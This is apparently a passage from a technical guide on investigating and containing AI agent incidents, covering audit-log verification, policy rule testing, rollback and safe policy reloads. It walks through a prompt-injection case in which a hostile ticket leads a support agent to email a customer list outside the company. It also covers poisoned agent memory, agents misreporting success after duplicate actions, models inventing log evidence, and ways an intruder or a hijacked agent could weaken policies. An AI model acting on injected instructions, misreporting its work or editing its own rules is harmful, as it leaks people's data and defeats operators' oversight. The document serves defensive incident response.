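The summary at the end can mislead. A sample result from AWS shows 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files as valid, but the log file count leaves out any files listed in the invalid digest, because the command couldn't check them. An hour with no activity still produces a valid digest with an empty list, so investigators can distinguish it from an hour whose digest is missing.

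In a hypothetical example, an agent used a cloud storage service, and investigators compare the agent's log with the service's log for 13:00 to 15:00.

| Step | Calls in the agent's log | Requests in the service's log |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the two-hour window | 431 | 437 |
| Blocked by policy, so never sent | 12 | |
| Left to match | 419 | 437 |
| Matched by request identifier | 413 | 429 |
| Unmatched | 6 | 8 |

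The matched figures differ because eight of the calls were large uploads, each of which took three requests ($405 + 8 \times 3 = 429$). Of the six unmatched calls, four timed out before reaching the service. The agent's log shows the other two as successful, so either the logged results were false or the calls went to a different account. Of the eight unmatched requests, three belong to calls the agent made just before 13:00. The remaining five have no entry in the agent's log.

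Comparing the totals would have shown a difference of 18 without explaining it. Matching individual calls leaves seven to investigate. The service's log also gives the source address of the five unexplained requests. If they came from the gateway's machine, something there made them without the logger recording them. If they came from elsewhere, someone may be using stolen credentials, which the agent's log could not have captured. After removing the three early calls, the agent's log accounts for 429 of 434 requests, or 98.8%, but the other five could still be the theft.

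This method depends on both logs recording the same identifier for each request. Without it, investigators have to match entries by time, action and file name, and two identical calls a second apart will be ambiguous. Scripts make matching harder because one logged command may produce hundreds of requests.

Proving a violation takes less evidence than ruling one out. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authenticated action and a complete record of the agent's permissions can prove that the agent exceeded them. To show that it never did, investigators need independent records that would have revealed any violation. Here, they could rule out violations only for the storage service, and only if its log covers every type of request.

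### Rebuilding the sequence of events

To build the timeline, investigators start from the harmful action, collect every record that shares its run identifier, and then follow the handovers to other agents. In Tallam's design, shared identifiers link all the records of a workflow, so investigators can see which records are missing from a partial set. This works only if a surviving record refers to the missing one. Otherwise, investigators need an outside source to discover that a record is missing.

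Searches should run on the verified copy. Bernstein's query command doesn't recheck HMACs, so a search of the live log could return altered records without warning. A separate command checks the chain between two known fingerprints before exporting the records in that range.

Within one log, the chain shows the order in which the logger wrote the records, even if its clock was wrong. To combine several logs, investigators need to correct for differences between clocks, which they can measure using the calls matched during reconciliation. If the storage service's times are typically 2.4 seconds later than the gateway's across 413 calls, most of that gap is probably clock error, with some network delay. Investigators should then leave two events from different logs unordered if they fall within a second of each other, unless one clearly caused the other.

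Investigators should cite the records behind each event in the timeline and mark the event as recorded, inferred or unresolved. For instance, OpenParallax writes separate entries when an agent proposes an action and when the action succeeds or fails. A proposal with no later entry is unresolved, because the action may have run just before the logger stopped.

### Checking what language models find in the log

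Language models can read a log far faster than people can, as Hugging Face found in July, but METR has seen them miss data and invent it, so their findings need checking. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim et al., 2026) tests for a less obvious problem, where a model gives the right answer without the evidence to support it.

The researchers used 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the software had prompted the agent to list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as `in-3`. The researchers then gave the logs to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to investigate. One question was which earlier records contained a given value, such as the account number for a payment. Another was which of those records the agent had cited. Answering the second question often required a table linking each label to a record, which the researchers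 sometimes withheld.

Without the table, 28 cases were unanswerable, and the correct response was to say so. Sonnet named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers matched the full record. Luna named a source in 21, and 12 matched. Sonnet had correctly located the value in all 64 cases, so it could find the text but guessed at the link. Checking with a second model wouldn't have solved this, because in 11 cases both models gave the same unsupported answer, which happened to be right.

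Adding the table helped, but Sonnet still gave supported answers in only 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in only 21. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the label gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Both models ran with their reasoning modes off, and the test covers one simulated environment, so the error rates may not carry over to stronger systems or real investigations. The program's perfect score also applies only to questions that text matching can answer.

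Investigators can use the same division of labour. The model proposes findings, and each one must give a record number, the exact value and the link it relies on. A program then confirms four things:

- the record exists in the verified copy;
- it contains the value;
- it comes before the action it supposedly explains;
- a field in the log states the link.

If the last test fails, the finding stays unresolved, even if it is plausible. Yun and colleagues also recommend recording which evidence the model had, because a table found later can support a finding that was originally a guess.

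This check catches invented evidence but not omissions. A program can catch omissions by listing every action of a given type, such as every outgoing email, and requiring the model to classify each one. A person should read the records behind any conclusion about motive or responsibility, because a text search can't confirm it. The log may also contain the hostile instructions that misled the original agent, so the model reading it should have no tools that can change anything.

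### Checks at startup and on a schedule

Regular checks shorten an investigation by establishing a recent point at which the log was sound. Bernstein checks the last 100 records whenever it starts. The guide also suggests running a full check every 15 minutes and alerting on-call staff if it fails. The full check is necessary because the startup check would miss an edit to record 500 of a 10,000-record log.

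Verifying the log is fast. Li found that on a synthetic log of 200 records, PRISM took an average of 2.9 milliseconds to verify the chain, or 5.3 milliseconds with anchors included. If the time grows in proportion to the number of records, a million records would take about 15 seconds, or 27 seconds with anchors.

The scheduled command in Bernstein's guide checks only the HMAC chain, so it would pass a log with its last records missing. Bernstein can also save a Merkle root for its daily files, but it stores the root in the same directory as the log. Operators should copy each root elsewhere and compare every new head and count with the previous ones. It is safer to run the whole check from another machine, with an alert if a result doesn't arrive, because an intruder on the gateway could switch off a local job.

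The check should also report writes that never reached the log. waxseal counts these separately from chain errors and distinguishes "none" from "not measured".

### Returning to service without a verified log

If the log fails its check, no outside copy exists and the service can't stay down, the operator should keep the broken log unchanged. Recomputing the fingerprints would make the log pass but destroy the evidence of what changed, and Bernstein's guide forbids it. Bernstein won't seal a broken chain unless the operator uses a special option, which records the damage without making the log appear sound.

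The restored service then starts a new chain with a new key, in case an intruder has the old one. The chain's first record should contain the fingerprint of the preserved copy, the last head and count, the reason for the break and the name of the person who approved the restart. The operator should anchor that record outside the gateway before any agent runs.

What happened during the unverified period remains unknown, so the operator has to plan for the worst plausible case by replacing every credential the agents could have used in that time and checking important data against outside records. Until the investigation finishes, it makes sense to allow only tools whose actions another system also logs, so that the new record doesn't depend on the gateway alone. If the machine may be compromised, a new chain on it offers little assurance, so the operator should rebuild the machine first.

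The incident report should list which records the investigators verified, which they found altered or removed, and which they couldn't check. In the eight-record example, it would list records 1 to 3, 6 and 7 as verified, record 5 as altered, record 9 as removed, and records 4 and 8 as unconfirmed.

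## Choosing and testing the policy change

Suppose investigators find an outside copy of record 5 from the damaged eight-record log. It shows that the support agent emailed the customer list to `archive@files-sync.example`, an address outside the company, after reading a ticket that contained an instruction to do so. The operator needs a rule that prevents a repeat without stopping the agent's normal work.

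### Three rules for one harmful email

Here are three candidates in a simplified policy language:

```yaml
# Address rule (too narrow)
deny: email.send
when: to == "archive@files-sync.example"

# Outside-email rule (too broad)
deny: email.send
when: to is outside the company

# Data rule (adequate)
hold for approval: email.send, web.upload, files.share
when: destination is outside the company
  and data_class == "customer-confidential"
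  and not (destination == ticket.customer_address
           and data_owner == ticket.customer)
```

An attacker can get around the address rule by using a new address. The outside-email rule would stop the attack, but it would also block the replies to customers that are the agent's job. The data rule restricts sending confidential data to someone it doesn't belong to, which is what made the email harmful. It covers three tools because an agent that can't email the list might upload it instead.

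Both conditions in the data rule's exception are necessary. If the rule checked only that the message went to the customer on the ticket, an attacker could open a ticket and ask for everyone's details. The rule must also check whose data the message contains. The sample log record had no field for this, so the gateway would have to add one, for instance by recording which customers' files the run has opened.

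Translating a rule into code can also weaken it. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls and tests them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, the same injected calendar event got past the check with both models tested, because the compiled check was weaker than the written clause. Fixing this requires a change to the code. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address named in the user's request. The written policy didn't forbid this, so the policy itself needs to change.

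### What to restrict first

If the harm is continuing, the operator can't wait for a tested rule. There are five common restrictions, and an operator can combine them.

| Restriction | When it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a tool | The harm came through one tool that the service can do without for a while | Other tools with the same effect |
| Narrow its arguments | Harmful calls differ from legitimate ones in a field the enforcement point can read | Variations that nobody foresaw |
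| Require approval | Only a person can tell the calls apart, and there are few enough to read | Reviewers' mistakes |
| Pause the agent | Nobody knows the route yet, or the harm involves several tools | Requests already sent; use of stolen credentials |
| Revoke credentials | A secret may have leaked, or the operator no longer trusts the enforcement point | Data already copied; other software that needs the same credential stops working |

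In the example, the operator could deny all three outbound tools at once, then switch to the data rule after testing it. If the agent had also read a password, the operator would need to revoke the password as well.

Approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks if reviewers can't see what is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. An approval request should therefore show the full recipient, the data and the reason for the hold.

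### Replaying the log under both policies

An operator can test a proposed rule by running recorded actions through the old and new policies and comparing the decisions. Uber does this for its access policies without changing its live systems. It loads the current policies into one local authorisation engine and the proposed ones into another, then feeds both the same access logs. Li lists offline policy simulation among the functions of PRISM's command-line tool.

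Replaying recorded runs works for testing policies that check each call separately. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested Progent this way, which checks the tool and arguments of every call. It couldn't test CaMeL this way because CaMeL replaces the agent's loop with a separate planner and executor, and so has to run live.

The log must also contain everything the policy uses. OpenClaw's built-in log leaves out arguments, so an operator couldn't use it to replay the data rule. With PRISM, the replay would also have to restore the session's risk score as it was at the time of each call.

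Suppose the support agent's verified log contains 2,400 emails from the past 30 days, all of which the old policy allowed. Investigators have identified six as harmful. Four went to the address named in the address rule, and two went to another outside address. The other 2,394 emails are legitimate: 1,950 replies to the customer on the ticket, 330 internal messages and 114 messages to suppliers. Of the supplier messages, 23 contain confidential customer details, such as a delivery address.

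| Policy | Harmful emails stopped, of 6 | Legitimate emails stopped, of 2,394 |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0 | 0 |
| Address rule | 4 | 0 |
| Outside-email rule | 6 | 2,064 (86.2%) |
| Data rule | 6 | 23 (1.0%) |

The data rule would hold less than one legitimate message a day, which a person could easily review. Staff should read all 29 emails that the old policy and the data rule handle differently, in case investigators mislabelled some. They should also sample the emails that both policies allow, since these could include unnoticed harm.

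Even a small false alarm rate matters at this volume. In Li's preliminary benchmark, the full PRISM system blocked 42 of 44 attacks (95.5%) and 5 of 36 harmless cases (13.9%). Blocking the support agent's legitimate emails at that second rate would stop more than 330 of them. Li wrote some of the harmless cases to provoke false alarms, so the real rate could be much lower, and operators can find it only by replaying their own traffic.

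Stopping six harmful emails out of six is weak evidence that a rule works. Even if the six were independent, the result would be consistent at 95% confidence with a rule that stops only 61% of such emails, and these six came from one incident. The operator should add variations by hand, such as a new address, a list split across several emails, and an upload instead of an email.

Ready-made simulators may omit the incident. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* reports which access attempts from the last 90 days would have a different result under the proposed policy. For deny policies, according to Google Cloud, the replay period usually ends one day before the simulation but can end as many as ten days before. The simulator also considers only each user's most recent attempt to use a permission on a resource, Google Cloud says, so it can't count how many legitimate actions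 a rule would block. Both limits are reasons to replay the verified copy of the agent's own log.

### How the agent reacts to a refusal

Suppose a recorded run has twelve tool calls and the new policy refuses the fifth. The agent made calls 6 to 12 after the fifth had succeeded, so they don't show what it would do after a refusal. It might ask the user for help, try another tool, give up, or reword the email, as the agent did in Nian and colleagues' example. A replay should mark everything after the first changed decision in a run as unknown.

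*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) samples a model's request once and replays it unchanged under four policies, resetting the service each time. If a policy denies the request, the model gets one more decision. The paper leaves that decision out of the comparison between policies because it depends on a refusal that the model may not have received under the other policies.

To find out how an agent reacts, the operator has to run it live in a sandbox with the new policy, starting just before the refusal. The model's output varies, so one run isn't enough. Even if the agent finds no way around the rule in 30 independent runs, the true rate at which it finds one could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

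An operator can also turn the incident into a permanent test. *Chronicle* (2026) combines a recorded incident with one assertion, such as "the tool refused this call". It reuses the model's recorded output but runs the tool's current code, so the test shows whether a new check in the tool rejects the original arguments. If the test also reused the tool's recorded result, it would produce the same unsafe outcome with or without the check.

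### Automating the response with AIR

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, ICML 2026) describes a system that leaves most of this work to the agent. The system detects an incident during a task, guides the agent through the repair and has it write a rule to prevent a repeat.

An AIR rule has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in ordinary language, and a remedy that describes how to contain and repair it. For example, one rule applies to the tool that runs Python code. Its check is whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory, and its remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there.

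After every tool call, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool. The agent evaluates their checks using the state of its environment, the latest tool result and some recent context. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy with its own tools and ends the original task.

AIR then has the agent write a guardrail rule based on its plan, the tool call, the resulting state and the check. In the example, the guardrail blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. In later tasks, the agent compares each plan with the guardrails before it acts.

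Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all using GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that does household tasks in a simulation, and one that operates a web browser. They wrote the rules and judged the outcomes by hand. The table totals their results across risk categories and gives percentages of all incidents.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Rules | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
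|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 25 | 567 | 542 (95.6%) | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 535 (94.4%) |
| Household | 250 | 31 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (93.7%) | 138 (96.5%) |
| Browser | 210 | 24 | 47 | 44 (93.6%) | 43 (91.5%) | 43 (91.5%) |

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only 7 of its 25 risk categories. Xiao and colleagues treat the other 445 incidents, 78% of the total, as irreversible, so AIR could only try to prevent them from happening again.

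Some of the code agent's figures are also hard to reconcile. For one kind of programming bug, AIR detected 19 of 30 incidents but prevented 25 repeats, although it is supposed to write a guardrail only after detecting an incident. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low detection count to tasks in which the agent never produced the bug. But by their definition, the 30 incidents should include only tasks in which the agent produced it.

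AIR raised no false alarms in 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, so that test covered few complete workflows. Xiao and colleagues report no equivalent test for the code agent.

The checks slow the agents down. Judging an incident took about 7 seconds for the code agent, 9 for the household agent and 12 for the browser agent. Repairs took between 11 and 26 seconds, and writing a guardrail took between 36 and 94 seconds. Harmless tasks took 44% longer in the household simulation and 40% longer in the browser. Because AIR checks for incidents after a tool has run, it can't prevent the first harmful call.

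Two further experiments removed parts of the system. Without a written remedy, the agent had to work out its own repair, which took about 30% longer. The success rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0% for the household agent and from 97.7% to 76.6% for the browser agent.

Xiao and colleagues tested the guardrails by running a sample of risky tasks three times, starting without guardrails and adding or refining them after each incident.

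| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A few guardrails prevented many incidents, but each round used the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the guardrails work on new attacks. It also doesn't show how many legitimate tasks they would block, which an operator can estimate by replaying normal traffic.

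Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the incident rules and used them without correction. The detection rate fell to 84.6% for the code agent, 96.0% for the household agent and 88.6% for the browser agent. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that covered putting a metal fork in a microwave but missed other dangerous objects. Others were too broad, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire. Some remedies were impossible, including "restore deleted file". Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check the rules a model writes.

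### Letting the agent judge its own incident

AIR relies on the agent that caused the incident to recognise and repair it. If a hostile web page misled the agent, the page's text may still be in its context when it evaluates the check. That text could include a false claim that the file transfer was authorised, or that the repair requires another upload. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest sending low-confidence cases to a person. That wouldn't help when the agent is confident but wrong. None of the tests they describe uses an attack aimed at the check.

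Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems gives some reason for doubt. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response in any run fully removed the faulty information or plan. Often the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that caused the error. These agents had no AIR rules specifying what to look for, and a language model annotated the runs without a human check, so the figures don't directly estimate how AIR would perform.

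The automatic repair can also destroy evidence. AIR's example remedies delete the copied file or the phishing email, which investigators may need. A safer design would save a copy first, have a separate program or model judge the incident, and limit the repair to a short list of permitted actions. The operator should also turn each guardrail into a rule at the enforcement point, because AIR's guardrails examine the agent's plan, and the tool call that follows may not match it.

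### Damage that a new rule leaves in place

A policy controls only future actions, and it can't prevent every future failure. Wang and colleagues judged that rules checked at each tool call would have covered 30 of their 95 failed runs, and that such rules were the most direct remedy in only 3. They didn't rerun the agents with the rules in place. Almost all the runs were question-answering or programming tasks that affected no outside system, so the share of failures covered could be quite different for security incidents.

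If the agent has deleted data, the operator needs a backup to restore it, and anything written since that backup may be lost. A sent email can't be recalled reliably. The operator can tell the people whose data it contained and ask the recipient to delete it, but has to assume that the recipient kept a copy.

A leaked secret remains usable until the service that accepts it revokes it. If an attacker is using the secret, the operator should revoke it immediately and accept the outage. Otherwise, the operator can issue a replacement, move legitimate software to it and then revoke the old one. Any sessions or tokens created with the old secret may need to be revoked separately. The operator should also search the service's own log for uses of the secret between the leak and the revocation.

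Poisoned memory can restart the incident. Suppose the agent saved a note from the hostile ticket telling it to send customer lists to the archive address. The data rule would hold the email, but the note would still influence other decisions. The agent might also have copied the instruction into a summary, a reusable skill or a message to another agent, so deleting the original note isn't enough.

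In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish stopping a harmful event from repairing its cause. They point out that one successful route is enough to demonstrate an attack, but a recovery has to deal with every place where the poisoned information could become active again. They found little evidence on how to repair information derived from a poisoned entry, or on what happens once the agent starts learning again.

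The operator can trace the derived copies if the log records which sources the agent used for each memory entry. The safest course is then to quarantine the original and everything derived from it, and run the agent on tasks for which it would normally retrieve those entries. If the log doesn't record sources, restoring the whole memory to its state before the hostile ticket is safer, although the agent also loses legitimate entries added since.

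### Rollback and compensating actions

Rollback returns a system to a saved state. It suits files, databases and agent memory that the operator controls. A compensating action offsets an effect that rollback can't undo, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, classifies tool effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible.

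Compensation, such as refunding a charge, doesn't erase the original event. The customer still sees the charge and may have paid an overdraft fee because of it. The refund can also fail, so the operator should log it as a separate action and check its result.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state carries a different risk. The agent may repeat actions because it loses its record of what it did after that point. Suppose an agent saves its state at 14:00, pays a supplier at 14:05, and is restored to the saved state at 14:10. The invoice now looks unpaid to the agent, so it pays again. The second request may differ slightly from the first, so the payment service may not recognise it as a repeat. Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis that demonstrated double payments of this kind and found five types of rollback failure across five agent frameworks.

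The remedy is to keep the record of completed outside actions separate from the state that rollback restores. Before a restored agent acts, the gateway checks that record. Wang and colleagues compare several research systems, including ACRFence and Cordon. ACRFence either returns the recorded result of an irreversible action or treats the restored run as a new branch. Cordon holds outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked them together, which leaves less to undo. Neither system can reverse an action once an outside service has carried it out.

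Rollback may also bring back the original fault. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

### Retrying an action with an unknown outcome

Stopping a gateway during containment can interrupt an action. The log then shows that the policy allowed a payment but not whether it went through. Retrying could charge the customer twice, and not retrying could leave a bill unpaid.

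Sah and colleagues simulated this fault by letting an action succeed and then dropping the confirmation. The two small open-weight models they tested completed 83.5% of tasks when no fault was introduced. On tasks they could complete normally, the models recovered from the lost confirmation 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested nine recent models on a wider range of faults, over 25,930 trials. The strongest models usually checked whether an action had taken effect before they retried it. When the check could show this, they duplicated only 0.5% of actions. When the original request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and they created a duplicate in 56% of trials. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of trials.

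More careful checking can't fully solve this. Suppose a payment request times out at time $t_0$. Either the request is lost, or the service will carry it out at $t_0 + \delta$. Let $\lambda$ be the delay before a payment appears in the service's records. Until $t_0 + \delta + \lambda$, any check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes a lost payment within time $T$ must send it again by $t_0 + T$. If

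$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

the agent also sends it again when the original is merely late, and the customer pays twice.

If the service guarantees that no request takes longer than $\Delta$, the agent can wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$ and then check, but few services publish such a limit. A better solution is to attach an identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. When every action in Jiapeng Li's test accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

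Keys prevent duplicates only if the service recognises them. In Sah and colleagues' test, adding keys to every action lowered the duplicate rate only from 53.3% to 45.4%, because just three of the twelve tasks used a service that recognised them. Those three tasks produced no duplicates.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. This can fail because a retry gets a new key if the agent words it differently, as Wang and colleagues warn, or if it falls in the next time window. The gateway should instead save the exact request and its key before sending the request, and reuse both for any retry.

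Before a paused agent resumes, the operator should list every call that has an "allow" decision but no result, and check the outside service's records for each one. The operator shouldn't rely on the agent's own report, because agents in Jiapeng Li's test reported success in 90% of the trials in which they had duplicated an action. If the action is missing and the service accepts keys, the gateway can resend the saved request with its original key. Without a key or a published time limit, a person should contact the service before anyone repeats a payment or other action that is hard to reverse.

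## Loading a new policy into running agents

The operator now has a tested rule, and the gateway's agents are still running. Suppose version 41 was the policy in force during the incident, version 42 is the emergency ban on the three outbound tools, and version 43 is the data rule that will replace the ban. A careless hot reload can leave agents under the wrong rules, or briefly under none.

### The reload step by step

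1. The policy's author gives the new version the next number and signs the file, number included, with a private key that never touches the gateway.
2. The file reaches the gateway through a watched folder, regular polling or a push from a server.
3. The gateway checks the signature, which rules out a forged policy, and the number, which rules out an old one.
4. It parses and validates the file, then runs the new rules on a few known cases. A file can be perfectly valid and still block every email because of one misplaced condition.
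5. It builds the new evaluator (the compiled rules that the enforcement point consults) in memory while the old one goes on deciding calls. An error up to this point changes nothing.
6. It logs the fingerprints of both versions, then changes a single reference so that the next decision uses the new evaluator.
7. It keeps the old evaluator in case the operator needs to go back.

In pseudocode:

```
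reload(file):
    check_signature(file, publisher_key)
    if file.number <= last_number: reject
    new = build(validate(parse(file)))
    if new gets any known case wrong: reject
    log("loading", old=current.fingerprint, new=new.fingerprint)
    with exclusive lock:
        save last_number = file.number
        previous = current
        current = new
    log("loaded", current.fingerprint)

run(call):
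    with shared lock:
        policy = current
        decision = policy.check(call)
        log(call, decision, policy.fingerprint)
        if decision == "allow": start(call)
```

Many calls can hold the shared lock at once, but the reload has to wait until all of them have released it. Once "loaded" appears in the log, no call can start on a decision made under the old policy. This works only if `start` hands the request to the tool and returns immediately. If it waited for the result, a ten-minute download would delay the reload by ten minutes.

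The gateway must store `last_number` on disk so that it survives a restart, in a location the agent can't write to. At startup, the gateway should load the stored policy only if its number matches `last_number`. If the log has a "loading" entry with no "loaded" entry after it, the gateway probably crashed near the swap, and the investigator has to check the fingerprints on the calls that followed.

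The version number check also applies when the operator rolls back to an earlier policy. Once the gateway has accepted version 43, it will reject version 42, so the operator has to sign a version 44 that contains the rules of 42. The switch is quick because the gateway has already compiled those rules and saved the evaluator. The operator should normally return to the emergency ban rather than to version 41, which allowed the incident.

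### How the file reaches the gateway

OpenClaw's file watcher usually detects a configuration edit within moments. But the operating system sometimes fails to report an edit, and the background check that would catch it runs only every five minutes, so detection can take that long, according to OpenClaw. Changes made through the running gateway bypass the file watcher, so in an incident the operator should use the gateway rather than a text editor.

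Polling has a more predictable delay. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used program that evaluates policies for other software, downloads them in packages called bundles. In the sample configuration in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, OPA polls the server for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds. With long polling, the server holds each request open until it has an update or the request times out, so a new policy arrives almost at once. If the server doesn't support long polling, OPA falls back to regular polling, and an emergency ban may take 20 seconds longer than planned if the operator hasn't tested for this.

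Someone who can block the connection can keep the old policy in force indefinitely, because OPA continues with the bundle it has. The operator should check which version each instance is running instead of assuming that a published policy has arrived. OPA's Go library documentation, *package bundle*, lists separate status fields for the active revision, the last successful download and the last successful activation. If the download is recent but the active revision is old, the new policy arrived but OPA couldn't activate it.

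### Half-loaded policies

Suppose the gateway applies version 43 by deleting the rules of version 42 and then adding the new ones. For a few milliseconds, no rule covers outbound email. If the gateway allows calls that match no rule, an agent can send the customer list in that gap. If it blocks them, legitimate replies fail for no visible reason. The gateway can avoid the gap by building the new evaluator separately and then switching a single reference to it, as long as each decision uses the same evaluator from start to finish.

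A gateway can also read an incomplete file. YAML, the format of the example rules, often remains valid when the end is missing, so a gateway that reads the file while an editor is still saving it could load only the first three of five rules without an error. OpenClaw waits until the file stops changing before reading it. A signature over the whole file gives stronger protection because a truncated file fails the check.

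Splitting a policy into parts creates the same problem on a larger scale. The data rule might come in one OPA bundle and the list of customers' addresses in another. OPA doesn't guarantee which bundle loads first, so a rule that depends on the list may fail to match anything until the list loads. Conflicting bundles can also put OPA into an error state. OPA's documentation recommends combining policy and data centrally wherever possible, which also gives the operator one fingerprint for everything that affects a decision.

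### Replaying an old policy

Version 41 has a genuine signature. If an intruder saved a copy and can write to the server that distributes policies, they can serve it again after the operator has published version 43. A gateway that checks only signatures will accept it and restore the vulnerability that caused the incident.

OPA's documented checks don't prevent this. They confirm the signature, the list of files, the hash of each file and an optional scope label. A signed bundle may include its signing time, but OPA ignores this during verification. The revision field is a text label, such as a Git commit hash, and has no order. OPA lets developers supply their own verification code, so an operator could put a number in the bundle's signed manifest and reject any bundle with a lower number than the last one accepted.

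OPA also accepts unsigned bundles unless the operator has configured signature verification for that bundle. Its delta bundles, which update data without resending everything, don't support signing, and a delta bundle with an empty list of changes erases all the data. An operator who keeps a list of blocked destinations as data should therefore send it in full, signed bundles. The `opa eval` and `opa test` commands don't verify signatures, so a policy that passes its tests may still fail to load in production.

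OpenClaw treats direct file edits as untrusted until they pass validation, but validation checks only an edit's form, and the reload guide describes no check of who made it. If a hijacked agent can edit the configuration file, it can weaken the rules, and hot reload will apply the change without a restart. The agent's account should therefore have no write access to that file. OpenClaw's `off` mode also makes ordinary changes wait for a manual restart, but this slows the operator's emergency changes too.

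### An action approved under the old policy

The swap itself can be flawless and a forbidden action can still follow it. Suppose version 41 requires a person to approve outside emails.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:06:50 | An agent asks to email the customer list to an outside address, and the gateway holds the request |
| 14:06:58 | A reviewer approves it under version 41 |
| 14:07:10 | The gateway loads version 42, which bans outbound email |
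| 14:07:31 | The mail tool sends the message |

The email goes out 21 seconds after the ban. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the facts changed between the check and the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists "checked once, trusted forever" among the recurring causes of security failures in coding agents. It adds that people first notice many of these bugs through audit records. The gateway can log the policy version at the decision and again when the call starts. A search for records where the two versions differ will then find every such case.

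The flaw exists in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did next. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. The paper also found that LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, run approved calls without rereading the approval.

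#### Let it finish, cancel it or check again

Letting approved work finish is the least disruptive choice and suits actions that the new policy would still allow or that would do little harm. It is wrong for the customer list. OpenClaw does this for its internal hooks, which are handlers that run on events inside the gateway. An event already in progress finishes with the handler it started with.

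Cancelling stops more, but the operator may not know how far the action got. For example, a cancelled payment request may already have reached the bank. Idempotency keys and outside records help resolve this uncertainty. Cancellation works well for long actions that the gateway controls throughout, such as a running command. When an operator revokes a command on a device connected to OpenClaw, the gateway cancels any run of that command in progress and rejects later input and results. If the operator restores a narrowed permission, the stopped work doesn't resume.

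The best default for calls that haven't started is to check them again just before execution. OpenClaw does this for pending automatic approvals of new devices, comparing them with the current policy before it grants access. In the pseudocode, an approved call goes back through `run`, so the gateway would check the email at 14:07:31 against version 42, which is then current, and refuse it.

An approval given under one policy shouldn't automatically count under the next. The reviewer at 14:06:58 saw a request for an outside email, with no warning about whose data it contained. Under version 43, the same request needs approval from a reviewer who has seen whose data it contains. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, ties each delayed approval to a hash of the relevant state as read by the server. If the state changes before the action runs, the server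 refuses the action with a specific error code, so that the agent's software requests a new approval instead of retrying.

#### How close to the action the check can get

Even if a gateway checks the policy a millisecond before sending a request, that check can be out of date when the request takes effect, because the outside service may act on it several seconds later. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for combining agents' security controls, puts the final check in the component that carries out the action. Its prototype does this in memory, but according to the paper, real services have their own rules for simultaneous requests and partial failures.

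Santos-Grueiro calls the same idea commit-time authorization. When an action takes effect, the service must hold one complete justification for it. The approval must still be in force, the facts it relied on must be current, any earlier steps must be finished, the request must match what the approver saw, and the route to the service must still be permitted.

Before letting a change through, a program has to check that the same approval is both live and for the current version. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version and later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live, and version 8 is current. A program that checked separately for a live approval and a current version would find both and let the change through, although no live approval covers version 8.

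Santos-Grueiro built a component for this called CommitGate and tested it with LangChain. Across 23 runs, it refused 28 unauthorized changes that LangChain's ordinary path carried out. In tests with OpenHands, agents fixed bugs and then published the code. When the owner withdrew permission just before publication, a service that checked only whether the code had changed accepted all 12 forbidden releases, while the service protected by CommitGate accepted none. Compared with a simpler authorization check, CommitGate added less than 1 millisecond on average to an operation of 47 to 57 milliseconds.

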